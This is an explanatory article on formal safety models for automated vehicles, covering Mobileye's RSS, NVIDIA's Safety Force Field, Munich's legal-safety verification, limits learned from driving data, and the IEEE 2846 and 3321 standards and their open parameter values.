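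Where there are no lanes, as in a parking lot, RSS compares sets of possible paths. Two cars are at a safe distance if both could brake without their paths meeting, or if one could brake and stay clear of every path the other might take while continuing to drive normally. These sets are reachable sets restricted to what a driver might do within limits on acceleration and how sharply the car turns. The proper response is still to brake along one's own path, regardless of where the other car is.

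### Right of way and pedestrians

Where two routes cross, RSS first checks whether a driver without priority could still stop before reaching the other route. With the parameters of the following example, a driver approaching a main road at 10 m/s needs 18.6 meters to stop. If he comes closer than that, he must brake. Cars on the main road may continue normally in either case.

A green light gives priority in this sense, but it doesn't entitle a driver to hit someone who is already in the intersection. In the paper's example, a car is stuck in an intersection after its light has turned red, and another car approaches on green. The approaching car is far enough away to stop, so it must. Under the model, if one car is ahead in the intersection and the car behind could stop in time even if the car ahead braked, the car behind must respond, whatever color the light is.

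The same scheme applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. The paper considers someone standing in a residential street who might set off in any direction. It assumes she has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². In half a second she covers 25 centimeters and reaches 1 m/s, and she needs another 25 centimeters to stop. The car must therefore drive so that its own proper response keeps it at least 50 centimeters from where she was standing.

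With the same acceleration, the worst-case calculation required at least 3.2 meters between the pedestrian and the car's path. The whole difference lies in what she does after the first half second. In the worst case she can keep running. In RSS she notices the car and stops. The model allows for a moment's inattention from her but not for a decision to keep going. (Even 2 m/s² is no physical limit, as the authors put the sprinter Usain Bolt's acceleration at 3.09 m/s².)

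Where cars have priority, as on some roads with a sidewalk or at a pedestrian crossing when they have a green light, the ego vehicle may assume that a pedestrian on the sidewalk will stay there, and may drive at normal speed. It must brake if she steps out while it can still stop, but if she steps out too late for that and the car hits her, it isn't responsible. This closely matches the BGH's rule for an adult at the roadside. However, the paper's pedestrian examples don't distinguish between adults and children, although German and Austrian courts demand much more care around children.

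One of the examples contains what looks like an arithmetic error. A pedestrian runs along a residential road at 10 km/h, which the paper rounds to 2.7 m/s, with the same parameters as before. According to the paper, cars should not enter her route within roughly 15 meters ahead of her. The safe-distance formula gives 1.35 + 0.25 + 3.42, or about 5 meters. She would need 15 meters only if she slowed down at about 0.5 m/s², a quarter of the stated braking. The last version of the paper still gives 15 meters. The figure doesn't affect the definitions, but it makes the model look three times as cautious toward a running pedestrian as it is.

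### What the car may assume about places it cannot see

The rules so far apply to road users that the ego vehicle can see. The most cautious assumption about hidden places would be that each one contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. The paper gives the example of a junction where a building blocks the view of the main road. Under this assumption, the ego vehicle would never join the main road, because however slowly it edged forward, there could always be a car behind the building that is fast enough to make pulling out unsafe.

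RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that hidden road users do not exceed a certain speed, which depends on the place, who has priority and the layout of the road. Without this assumption, the ego vehicle could never see enough empty road to cross a main road safely. If it needs four seconds to cross and may assume that nobody on the main road drives faster than 60 km/h, it can go once it sees 67 meters of empty road.

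The ego vehicle may also rule out hidden situations that could arise only if someone had failed to respond properly. This matters most when it follows a car that may be hiding a stationary vehicle further ahead. If the driver in front swerves around that vehicle at the last moment, the ego vehicle is left heading straight for it. To be able to stop in time at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle would always have to stay at least its full braking distance behind the car in front, which is about 45 meters even with strong braking of 10 m/s² and no reaction time. The Mobileye team considers this incompatible with normal highway driving. RSS instead lets the ego vehicle assume that the driver in front keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. That driver would then brake in time, and so would the ego vehicle.

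If that assumption is wrong, the ego vehicle must respond as soon as it sees the obstacle, by swerving if there is room. If there isn't, it may hit the stationary vehicle, and according to the RSS paper, such an accident can have no clear culprit. The ego vehicle followed the rules and made an assumption that RSS permits, the stationary vehicle did nothing wrong, and the driver who swerved responded improperly but was not in the collision.

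Assumptions about hidden people matter just as much. The paper lists a child behind a parked car among its examples of blocked views, but says that the ego vehicle can assume a hidden pedestrian will not jump out in front of it, and that it need not slow down very much for hidden cars when it passes a parked bus. By contrast, the BGH required the care worker who passed the refuse truck to expect someone to come out from behind it without looking. RSS can express the court's rule because the maximum speed it assumes for hidden road users varies with the place. Someone would have to set that speed beside a working refuse truck to the pace of a few careless steps, and the car would have to recognize the truck.

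### Why proper responses prevent collisions

The proof for a single lane divides the journey into safe and dangerous periods. The journey begins safely because the ego vehicle may not set off in a dangerous situation. There is no collision while the gap to the car in front is at least d_min, because colliding cars have no gap between them. A dangerous period begins when the gap falls below d_min. At that moment the gap was still just long enough for the ego vehicle to stop behind the car in front, and the proper response makes it brake at least as hard as the formula assumed. The dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, either because the gap becomes safe again or because the ego vehicle stops and waits until it is safe to set off. The same argument applies to each later dangerous period, so the proof doesn't require predicting the whole trip.

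In real traffic the ego vehicle has many neighbors, and if they all behave in the worst possible way, it may be unable to avoid them all. RSS addresses this by defining each proper response as a limit on how the ego vehicle moves along or across its own lane, such as "brake by at least 5 m/s²". This limit does not depend on where the other car is. The ego vehicle can therefore work out its proper response to each neighbor separately and follow the strictest, which satisfies all the others.

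The guarantee would fail if the duties were slightly different. The RSS paper considers a rule that a driver must speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. If the car in front braked at the same moment, that driver would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS avoids this contradiction by making the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. The middle car's only duty to that driver is not to brake harder than b_max. The adversary set excludes a follower who accelerates into the car ahead, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

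If every road user makes the proper response, no two of them ever collide, a result called "utopia". A further argument, based on distance, extends this result to hidden road users. Two road users who are almost touching can see each other. If two are further apart and a third hides them from each other, the third is closer to each of them than they are to one another, so the argument has already shown that it responds properly to both. The hidden pair therefore may not rule out the situation on either side of the third, and each must allow for the other as though it could see it. The printed proof considers only views blocked by another road user. Where a building blocks the view, safety depends on people keeping to the assumed speeds.

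The result for a single car in mixed traffic is more modest. If it responds properly and still collides with someone it could see, the other party broke a rule. Mobileye goes a little further on its website, where it states its belief that an automated vehicle that follows the five rules will never cause an accident. This holds only in the model's sense of "cause", and only if the car perceives its surroundings correctly. (Whether avoiding responsibility is a good enough standard for the people who get hit is a separate question.)

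NVIDIA published a similar scheme, called Safety Force Field, in 2019. It gives each road user a safety procedure, typically braking to a stop while staying on course, and computes the region of space and time that the road user might occupy while carrying it out. If two road users' regions overlap, both must do at least as much to remove the overlap as their safety procedures would. If everyone does so, nobody collides. The main difference from RSS is that NVIDIA's scheme handles distances along and across the lane in a single calculation, whereas RSS checks them separately and then combines the results. Both schemes depend on an assumption about how hard other people will brake once they are in danger, so NVIDIA's needs much the same kind of limits on conduct as RSS.

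### What independent proofs confirmed and added

The Mobileye team wrote their proofs by hand, and several researchers have since tried to make them more rigorous. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restated the model as separate rules, one for each kind of traffic situation. Each rule pairs a condition that the ego vehicle can check now with a response that keeps it safe if the condition holds at the start. The safety proof assumes that other vehicles behave responsibly. In return, a second argument has to show that the ego vehicle's response is itself responsible, so that others can make the same assumption about it. Hasuo concedes that this second argument is not strictly a theorem, because the model's five principles are stated informally.

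His proof for two cars in one lane shows that the safe-distance formula depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. Under that condition, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, and the formula covers both moments. If b_min is larger, the formula can fail. For example, suppose there is no response time, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at only 2 m/s² from 10 m/s. Their stopping distances are 56.25 and 25 meters, so a gap of 32 meters looks sufficient, with 0.75 meters to spare at the end. But the rear car reaches the front one after 2.7 seconds, while both are still moving. The Mobileye paper suggests a higher b_min for automated cars because they can brake more effectively than typical human drivers. A designer who raised it above the braking assumed for the car in front would have to derive a new formula.

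Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the longitudinal rules with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits when the distance is safe. Otherwise, the rear car must brake by at least b_min. They proved that no controller that follows these rules leads to a collision between cars traveling in the same direction.

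The proof rests on a condition that remains true throughout the drive. If x_r and x_f are the positions of the two cars, then x_r ≤ x_f and

x_r + v_r²/(2b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2b_max)

Even with its gentlest permitted braking, the rear car would stop no farther along the road than the front car would with its hardest braking. In the example at 30 m/s, this takes a gap of about 34 meters. The other 24 meters or so of the safe distance cover the rear car's response time, including the extra stopping distance it needs if it speeds up while reacting.

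To get a complete proof, Strauss and Mitsch had to state explicitly that the cars start at a safe distance, that b_min is less than b_max, and that neither car reverses. They treat cars driving toward each other in a separate model and assume that a car must stop and change gear before it can move from one case to the other. They also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derived monitors that check during a drive whether the cars still behave as the model assumes. These checks are needed because the proof does not cover a drive that breaks the assumptions, such as one where the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² when the model assumes at most 8.

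Adding realistic delays complicates the idea of responsibility. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, gave each car a delay and found that two cars in the same accident may then have different blame times. It was also no longer obvious that every accident has a blame time. They still state a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be responsible for an accident. In practice, investigators would need to know each car's delay to tell when its duty to respond began.

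*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads the RSS rules as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. It treats the line between the two as dependent on what a particular society accepts. The original RSS paper expresses the rules through equations of motion, which made it impossible to derive their logical consequences, so the 2021 work adds a formal logic of obligations that does not depend on how the cars move.

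None of these proofs covers a complete automated car. Hasuo gives two reasons. The software that plans the car's movements includes machine learning and large numerical optimizations, so it is very hard to prove that it always obeys the rules. Each rule also applies to only one kind of situation, and the number of situations is huge. To address both problems, he recommends the simplex architecture. A complex planner drives the car most of the time, aiming for comfort and progress as well as safety. A much simpler module monitors the RSS conditions and, when they are about to fail, hands control to a second simple controller that carries out the proper response. The safety proof then has to cover only the monitoring module and the second controller. In situations that no rule covers yet, the complex planner drives as well as it can.

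A car with a failing sensor can satisfy the basic rules by stopping in a highway lane, but it should get to the shoulder. In 2022, Hasuo and several colleagues introduced an extension called goal-aware RSS, which guarantees that the car reaches such a goal without colliding on the way. Reaching the shoulder may involve slowing down, changing lanes more than once and then stopping at the right spot, so a single braking response isn't enough. Hasuo's team splits the maneuver into stages, derives a condition and a response for each, and combines them using a program logic, working back from the goal so that each stage ends in a state from which the next can safely begin. This gives the car more ways to respond, but the proof still relies on other drivers keeping within their assumed limits.

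## Can traffic law, data or observation narrow the worst case instead?

RSS replaces the game between two drivers with fixed formulas for distances and responses. Engineers can instead keep the reachability calculation but allow the other driver fewer options, provided they can justify each option they rule out. Some research groups justify these exclusions with traffic law, some with recordings of human driving, and some with what that driver has done in the last few seconds.

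### Legal safety

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a car that checks its plans as it drives, because every traffic situation is different. The car computes every position that it and the road users around it could occupy, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances. A plan is safe if the car's positions never overlap with anyone else's. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The guarantee holds only if road users behave in ways the model includes.

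Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, including Althoff, later restricted the model to lawful conduct. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the automated vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, list the assumptions that turn this into a calculation:

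- Nobody accelerates or brakes harder than a set maximum.
- Nobody drives backward in a lane.
- Nobody accelerates further after reaching a set top speed.
- Nobody changes into a lane that runs in the other direction.

The software takes a mathematical model for each type of road user, from trucks to pedestrians, and applies every control that these assumptions permit. The result is still a reachable set, but a much smaller one. For example, an oncoming car on a two-lane road could physically swerve across the center line. Under the last assumption, its reachable set ends at the line, so the ego vehicle can drive past.

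Only some of these limits come from traffic law. In their evaluation, the Munich researchers assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², a limit that appears in no traffic code. At that rate, the pedestrian in the earlier worst-case example gets only 2.4 meters from her starting point before the car stops, instead of almost 8. Much of the reduction for pedestrians therefore comes from an estimate of how people move, as it does in RSS.

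### A fallback maneuver for every plan

Even a set of lawful behaviors grows until it blocks the road if the car looks far enough ahead. The Munich method therefore commits the car to only a short stretch at a time. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a cycle that the car repeats throughout the drive:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what others will most likely do.
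2. The safety software finds the last point on that path from which the car can still reach safety, whatever lawful thing anyone does.
3. From that point it computes a fallback maneuver, which brakes if braking is enough and otherwise swerves into a neighboring lane.
4. The car follows the proposed path only if the software has found such a maneuver. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed the check, including that plan's fallback.

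The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill and stays there until a plan passes. Suppose it is now following a plan that has passed. In the next cycle, either a new plan passes or the car keeps the old one, whose fallback already allows for everything others may lawfully do. The car is safe in both cases, and the same argument applies to every later cycle.

A fallback that ended in a new danger would be useless, so it has to lead to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely. This could be a standstill in a suitable place, or a position far enough behind the next vehicle. The distance needed depends on whether the car would brake or swerve. The time to swerve into the next lane is

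t = √(2d/a) + δ

where d is the sideways distance, a the sideways acceleration and δ the delay of the steering. With the values from the Munich experiments (3.5 meters, 8 m/s² and 0.3 seconds), this takes 1.2 seconds. Suppose that the car is driving at 50 km/h behind another at the same speed, which may brake at 5 m/s². The car needs a gap of about 4 meters to swerve in time. To stop behind the other car, it needs about 9 meters, because the experiments limited its own braking to 4 m/s². If the next lane is free, the car can therefore wait longer before it intervenes.

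The calculation leaves out vehicles behind the car in its own lane because traffic law requires their drivers to keep a safe distance. The assumption about the driver behind therefore comes from the law, whereas Bahati and colleagues had to add it themselves.

This design separates the safety check from the rest of the driving software. The planner can be an unverified machine-learning system, because the car checks its proposals before carrying them out. Pek and Althoff tested this with a deliberately malicious planner, which chose random target speeds, weaved from side to side, and accelerated a BMW 7-series to about 10 m/s toward a foam dummy of a car. The safety software took over at the last possible moment, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the dummy.

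In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian stepped into the lane when it was too late to brake, and the BMW changed lanes at about 44 km/h. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments, but the other road users were foam dummies or existed only in the software, and they moved as the researchers had programmed them to.

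To see how often the method would intervene in real traffic, the researchers recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometer route near Munich on a March afternoon in 2019, then checked the driver's actions against the safety software. In the drive with the most interventions, the software would have triggered a fallback in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%.

The researchers examined each case by hand and judged slightly fewer than half of the interventions justified. Most of these occurred because the human driver was following too closely, and a few because a pedestrian suddenly entered the road. The other interventions, 0.87% of all checks, were false alarms. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. The route was fairly easy in this respect because the driver had the right of way on most of it.

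Most of the false alarms (61%) occurred because the legal model did not yet include right-of-way rules, so the software allowed for oncoming drivers turning left across the car's path when they should have waited. Leaving out a rule makes the car more hesitant but not less safe, while the risk comes from including a rule that people break.

### What happens when somebody breaks a rule

When a road user breaks an assumed rule, the Munich method drops only that rule, and only for that road user. For example, if a driver approaches on a side road faster than the assumed top speed, the software removes the speed limit from its model of that driver but still assumes that he will not reverse or drive on the wrong side. His reachable set grows, while everyone else's stays the same. If the ego vehicle detects the speeding car early enough, it can wait and let it pass.

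This works much less well when the first violation is also the dangerous one. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car are both doing 50 km/h, and the oncoming driver crosses the center line 30 meters ahead. The software immediately stops assuming that he will stay in his lane. But the cars will meet in 1.1 seconds, and with the values above the ego vehicle needs 1.2 seconds to change lanes and almost 4 to stop. Its stored fallback doesn't help either, because the software checked it under that same assumption.

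Pek and Althoff see an advantage in this arrangement because, if a collision still happens, the car's operator can show that someone else broke the traffic rules. They also criticize RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, since they may not do so in practice. That criticism is correct, but it also applies to legal safety.

The method also assumes lawful behavior for longer than the courts do. It widens a person's set only after a violation, whereas the BGH expects drivers to react to signs that one is coming. The refuse collector had broken no rule that the care worker could see, but the court still required her to allow for him. The method would handle the man on the bridge better. The BMW experiments assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, and he was running at 3.3 to 5 m/s, so his speed would have justified dropping that limit once a car detected him.

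### Learning the limits from recorded driving

Traffic law doesn't specify how hard people usually brake or how closely they pass each other. To learn these habits from data, it helps to know first where they would enter the worst-case calculation. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows that several existing approaches are the same Hamilton-Jacobi game with different settings. The settings are the controls each driver may use and whether each is trying to avoid a collision or cause one.

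| Approach | Ego vehicle in the game | Other driver in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | Avoids a collision, using any feasible control | Seeks a collision, using any feasible control |
| Forward reachable sets | Seeks a collision, using any feasible control | Seeks a collision, using any feasible control |
| NVIDIA's Safety Force Field | Seeks a collision, using only stopping maneuvers | Seeks a collision, using only stopping maneuvers |
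| RSS (without reaction times) | Brakes at a fixed rate | Brakes at a fixed rate |
| Constant motion | Keeps its speed and steering | Keeps their speed and steering |

The second row helps explain why forward sets are so restrictive. Checking whether two of them overlap amounts to checking whether the cars could collide if both drivers wanted them to.

Leung and Bajcsy's team then tried limits that depend on the situation. In one example, they reduced each driver's available steering as speed rises, down to 20% of the physical limit at top speed. In another, a car was merging in front of a faster one. They gave the car already in the lane less freedom to steer and accelerate, because the merging driver has the duty to yield. The unsafe regions changed noticeably in both cases. The team chose these limits by hand and proposed learning them from data next.

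Leung and colleagues took that step in 2022. They assume that reasonable drivers do not get themselves into positions where they can no longer avoid a collision. If so, recordings of such drivers should show how fast people are willing to approach each other at each distance.

In a simplified case with one car and one obstacle, suppose the driver's closing speed never exceeds k times the remaining gap. With k = 0.5 per second, she may approach at up to 10 m/s when 20 meters are left, but only 2 m/s when 4 meters are left. If one recorded driver was doing 12 m/s at 20 meters, k must be at least 0.6. The learning program searches for the tightest limit that fits the recordings. It heavily penalizes limits that exclude recorded actions and lightly penalizes limits that are looser than necessary.

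The real version has to limit steering and acceleration, which affect the gap less directly than speed does. Let h measure how far the other car is from an oval safety zone around the ego vehicle, with h = 0 at the edge of the zone. The learned rule is

h″ + (p₁ + p₂)h′ + p₁p₂h ≥ 0

Here h′ is the rate at which h changes, and h″ is the rate at which h′ changes. Because h″ depends on how both drivers steer, accelerate and brake, the inequality permits some controls and rules out others in every situation. The program learns p₁ and p₂, with larger values describing drivers who approach faster and brake or turn away later.

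The researchers learned these numbers from recordings of cars weaving past each other on a highway. They then solved the game again, letting the other driver do the worst thing that still leaves the ego vehicle a way to satisfy the rule. The ego vehicle moves second and has to satisfy it, which reverses the usual order. In the usual order, the other driver moves second and would have to keep both cars within the rule, which assumes that other drivers always behave responsibly.

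They compared the result with the full worst case and with two simpler assumptions. First they calculated which combinations of positions, headings and speeds each approach classifies as unsafe over the next two seconds. Then they used each approach to score recorded traffic on US 101 in Los Angeles. A negative score means the situation is classified as unsafe. The recordings contain no collisions, so ideally no score would be negative.

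| Assumption about others | States considered unsafe | Unsafe in the worst case, safe here | Safe in the worst case, unsafe here | Lowest score on US 101 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | 10.9% | – | – | −0.38 | 4.04 |
| Learned limits | 9.8% | 1.3% | 0.15% | −0.37 | 4.17 |
| Both cars brake fully | 11.9% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.13 | 4.52 |
| Both keep their velocity | 12.2% | 1.5% | 2.8% | −0.01 | 4.21 |

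The learned limits shrink the unsafe region by only about a tenth, but the space they free up is useful. In the team's example, the full worst case rules out driving next to a car in the neighboring lane, while the learned version allows it because it assumes that car will stay in its lane. The two simpler assumptions miss some dangers that the worst case includes. They also raise false alarms because they assume the ego vehicle can't swerve.

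The results from real traffic are less encouraging. In the closest encounters, the learned limits were practically as cautious as the full worst case, and they still scored at least one harmless moment below zero. The team says it is hard to tell from these scores whether any of the approaches is better. They haven't tested the method with a car that acts on it, and it handles only two vehicles at a time.

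More fundamentally, the learning is circular. The recordings contain only encounters that ended without a collision, and the method treats whatever people did in them as reasonable. Its guarantee then holds as long as other drivers behave like people who did not crash. Drivers who cause crashes may behave quite differently, and the data do not show how. The method also treats tailgating as reasonable when no collision followed, which loosens the limits for all drivers.

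The check on US 101 can't correct this, since a data set without collisions can reveal false alarms but not missed dangers. The team presents learning from safe driving alone as a strength because dangerous examples are rare and impractical to collect, though the method can use them where they exist. In 2021, Leung and colleagues had suggested also asking people to judge recorded situations, since a log of positions doesn't show how safe a situation was or what a driver should have done instead. Such judgments would at least partly remove the circularity, but they would also introduce the judges' opinions.

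### Watching the driver in front of you

The limits so far describe drivers in general, but a car can also adapt them to the particular driver it meets. Li and colleagues did this by sorting behavior into six modes: slowing down, driving steadily, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going around a roundabout. They took several thousand pairs of acceleration and turning rate from predicted paths at a T-intersection and a roundabout, grouped the pairs by similarity, and used the most extreme values in each group as the limits for that mode.

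Each of the six modes has its own backward tube, and the car uses the one that fits the other driver's predicted behavior. If none fits, it uses the tube for the full worst case.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. Li and colleagues multiply the probability that the predicted path is right by the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 95% and 90%, safety is guaranteed with a probability of about 86%, assuming the car's measurements are perfect. The method also assumes that drivers don't switch suddenly between modes. They usually don't, but if a driver starts to turn left and then changes her mind, her path is outside the set.

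*Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out another weakness. The predicted path doesn't account for what the ego vehicle is about to do, although people often slow down for a car that is gradually merging in front of them. The paper's method therefore estimates whether the other driver is a "follower", who adapts to the ego vehicle, or a "leader", who expects the ego vehicle to adapt. It updates this estimate using the driver's observed acceleration and braking.

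The method stores 200 acceleration patterns and a backward tube for each set of acceleration limits. It ranks the patterns by their likelihood for this driver, then combines their tubes, starting with the most likely, until the patterns cover 90% of the probability. With a threshold of 100%, it would again allow for every pattern.

The team tested this on 15 recorded encounters at a roundabout without traffic signals, all of which had ended safely. The full worst-case analysis flagged all 15 as unsafe, Li and colleagues' method flagged 9, and the new method flagged 4. In one encounter, the other driver was yielding and stopped 6 meters away. The first two methods would have stopped the automated car as well, while the new one would have let it proceed.

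This is a clear reduction in false alarms, but the sample is very small and, like the recordings from Los Angeles, contains no dangerous encounter that a method could have missed. The model also assumes that both cars stay on their expected paths and only change speed. The 90% depends on how well the model ranks the patterns. If it mistakes a leader for a follower, the ego vehicle may pull out in front of a driver who does not intend to slow down.

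In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider an autonomous car that must merge before its lane ends. The car records the strongest braking and acceleration it has seen from each nearby vehicle and assumes that the vehicle will stay within this range, without modeling what its driver wants. If a driver goes beyond the range, the range widens immediately and never narrows again.

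This matters a great deal when a car is close behind in the target lane. The worst case used for comparison is an acceleration of 7 m/s², roughly the most the tires could transmit. At that rate, a car gains 14 meters in two seconds over one that keeps its speed. If the strongest acceleration observed so far is 1 m/s², the planner predicts a gain of 2 meters.

In 300 simulated merges, another car accelerated unexpectedly while the automated car was trying to merge. With the observed limits, the automated car always merged ahead, and the smallest gap averaged about 4 meters. A planner that predicted the other cars would keep their speed succeeded in 92% of the runs, and in those the smallest gap averaged 15 centimeters. A planner for the full worst case also merged safely every time, but it always braked hard and let both other cars pass first. In a separate run, a planner that estimated intentions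 predicted that the other driver would make room. The driver slowed down less than predicted, and the gap shrank to 74 centimeters, compared with 2.66 meters for Zhou and colleagues' method.

The simulated drivers drew their accelerations from a fixed range, which suits a method that learns ranges. Even then, a short record can easily miss the extremes. If the n accelerations seen so far and the next one come in random order, the next one has a probability of 2/(n + 1) of being a new maximum or minimum. This is 40% after four observations and 2% after 99. Real accelerations do not come in random order. A driver who has cruised calmly for a minute has produced hundreds of observations, but none of them shows how hard he brakes when a tire bursts in front of him.

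### Sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses the same reasoning about rank order to put an error margin around any program's predictions. Suppose engineers have recordings of 99 encounters and a program that predicts where the other car will be in two seconds. They measure how far off the program was each time and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 meters, they draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

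If the new encounter is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the other car has at least a 95% chance of ending up inside the circle. The planner can treat the circle as the car's reachable set. The 95% probability holds even if the prediction program is poor, because larger errors produce a larger circle.

For a safety claim this is attractive, because it puts a number on how often somebody will act outside the adversary set. But the number covers less than it may seem to:

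- It is an average over all encounters. If 4% of them are dangerous merges, the set could fail in every one of these and still be right 95% of the time.
- It applies to the moment for which the engineers measured the errors. To cover a whole path, they have to rank the encounters by the largest error along the path, which gives wider sets.
- It requires new encounters to resemble the recorded ones. If the recordings come from a timid car and the new software drives more assertively, other people will react differently and the guarantee no longer holds.
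- Very low error rates need very large amounts of data. For a finite margin with an error rate of one in a million, the engineers need at least 999,999 recorded encounters.

Confidence-aware models address the third problem by checking during the drive whether the predictions still match what people do. According to Leung and colleagues, such a model relaxes the worst-case assumption while a person behaves as expected and tightens it again when they do not. One way to build such a model starts from a formula that Tian and colleagues also use for human choices, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is how good the action is from the person's point of view, and β is how reliably the person picks good actions.

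Suppose that yielding is better than pushing in by two units of Q. With β = 3, the model gives pushing in a probability of 0.25%, and a planner that ignores actions below 5% leaves it out. If the driver then does several things that had low probabilities under the model, the planner lowers its estimate of β. At β = 1, pushing in has a probability of 12%, so the planner includes it in the set. At β = 0, the model gives all actions the same probability, so the planner allows for all of them.

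This approach protects against a wrong model of a person as long as the person's behavior reveals the error in time. If a driver acts as predicted until the last second, the planner has no reason to enlarge the set before then. Leung and colleagues caution that the approach still depends on the quality of the prediction model, and that accurate models of human behavior are hard to obtain.

Any method that starts with a narrow set and widens it later can also fail because a position that was safe against the narrow set may already be unsafe against the wide one. Suppose the automated car has merged 10 meters ahead of a driver who is going at the same speed and has never accelerated at more than 1 m/s². If the driver now accelerates at 7 m/s² and the automated car can manage only 2.5 m/s², he reaches its bumper in 2.1 seconds. If the planner widens the set only at that point, it detects the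 danger too late to avoid it.

The car must have a fallback maneuver before another driver does something unexpected, as in the Munich method, and the planner must have checked that maneuver against more than the narrow set. Zhou and colleagues provide such a fallback for part of the merge. If the driver behind accelerates, the car can abandon the merge and return to its own lane, as long as it could still stop before that lane ends.

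## Who decides which behavior is reasonably foreseeable?

Every method described so far needs assumed values for other people's behavior, such as how hard the driver ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may walk. Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to set these values. In January 2022, the working group drafting IEEE's standard on the subject knew of only two such assumptions in any regulation. Germany lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations rule treats any braking by the automated car above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver, which implies that ordinary traffic should not require harder braking.

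### A standard that leaves the numbers open

IEEE (2022) published the standard, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022. It applies to "safety-related models", which include formulas like those of RSS, sets of written rules, and software that checks a car's plans as it drives. These models must account for the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users, which IEEE defines as behavior that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

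The definition contains no minimum rate. If pedestrians sprint into the road once in ten million encounters, that rate is measurable with enough recorded encounters. Under a literal reading, a company with a large fleet should therefore prepare for more kinds of behavior than a company with a small one, because it can measure rarer events. The word "credible" leaves room for judgment, but the definition doesn't specify whose.

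The working group started from common driving situations. For each one it listed the quantities that describe how another road user moves, kept those that matter for safety, and wrote an assumption about each. The draft of January 2022 has seven situations:

- driving behind another road user
- driving next to one
- driving between one ahead and one behind
- meeting a pedestrian or cyclist who is crossing the road
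- meeting oncoming traffic away from a junction
- approaching an intersection where the others are visible
- approaching an intersection where something hides them

A pedestrian may cross against the signal, and a driver may run a red light. Legal safety, a concept from researchers in Munich, doesn't account for either violation until it has begun.

The first situation is the simplest. The ego vehicle follows another road user in the same direction, nobody is behind it, a frontal collision is still avoidable, and no emergency maneuver is necessary. The draft gives one assumption for this case, and it is the same whether the road user ahead is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle:

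β(t) ≤ β_max

Here β(t) is how hard the road user ahead is braking at time t, and β_max is the hardest braking the model allows for. The draft requires a limit but gives no value for it.

Because the value is missing, developers can all take the required assumption into account and still get very different safe distances. In the earlier RSS example, with both cars at 30 m/s and a braking limit of 8 m/s² for the car in front, the safe distance was 58 meters. A limit of 6 m/s² would reduce it to 40 meters, and the German figure of 10 m/s² would increase it to 70.

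When a third vehicle follows the ego vehicle, the draft also assumes that the third vehicle's driver accelerates no harder than a set maximum, brakes at least as hard as a set minimum, and reacts within a set time. These limits exclude a driver who keeps accelerating into the car ahead, as does Bahati and colleagues' revised model.

The standard also describes ways to check whether a model considers the required assumptions, from formal proofs to road tests, but it doesn't define a passing result for any situation. IEEE states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. These limits are hard to reconcile with the working group's claim in its slides that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk. Because the standard sets no limit on braking or threshold for rarity, a developer can satisfy it at almost any level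 of risk.

Developers can find numbers in a free white paper that accompanies the standard and reviews 30 technical documents on how people move. The measurements depend heavily on where and how researchers took them. The fastest walkers in one laboratory reached 1.8 m/s, while pedestrians at a crosswalk in another study averaged 1.93 m/s. A developer who used the laboratory maximum as the limit would have excluded the average pedestrian at that crosswalk.

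### Choosing and updating the values

IEEE followed the standard with a guide to choosing the values, IEEE 3321-2024. Its board approved the guide in December 2024, and IEEE published it on April 28, 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The guide is a recommended practice, so its advice is not mandatory. Under the guide, developers first identify which of the standard's situations applies and which nearby road users matter. They then decide which assumptions hold for those road users and update them as the situation changes. Finally, they choose values or ranges and test them by comparing the safety model's resulting behavior with a performance target.

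The last task partly answers the objection about missing numbers. Suppose a developer tries a braking limit of 6 m/s², runs the model through recorded traffic and finds that the car follows too closely to meet the target for rear-end collisions. The developer then raises the limit and runs the model again. But the values now depend on the target, and IEEE describes the guide as allowing for "different kinds of performance objectives". A company that aims for smooth traffic and one that aims for very few collisions can both follow the guide and arrive at different limits.

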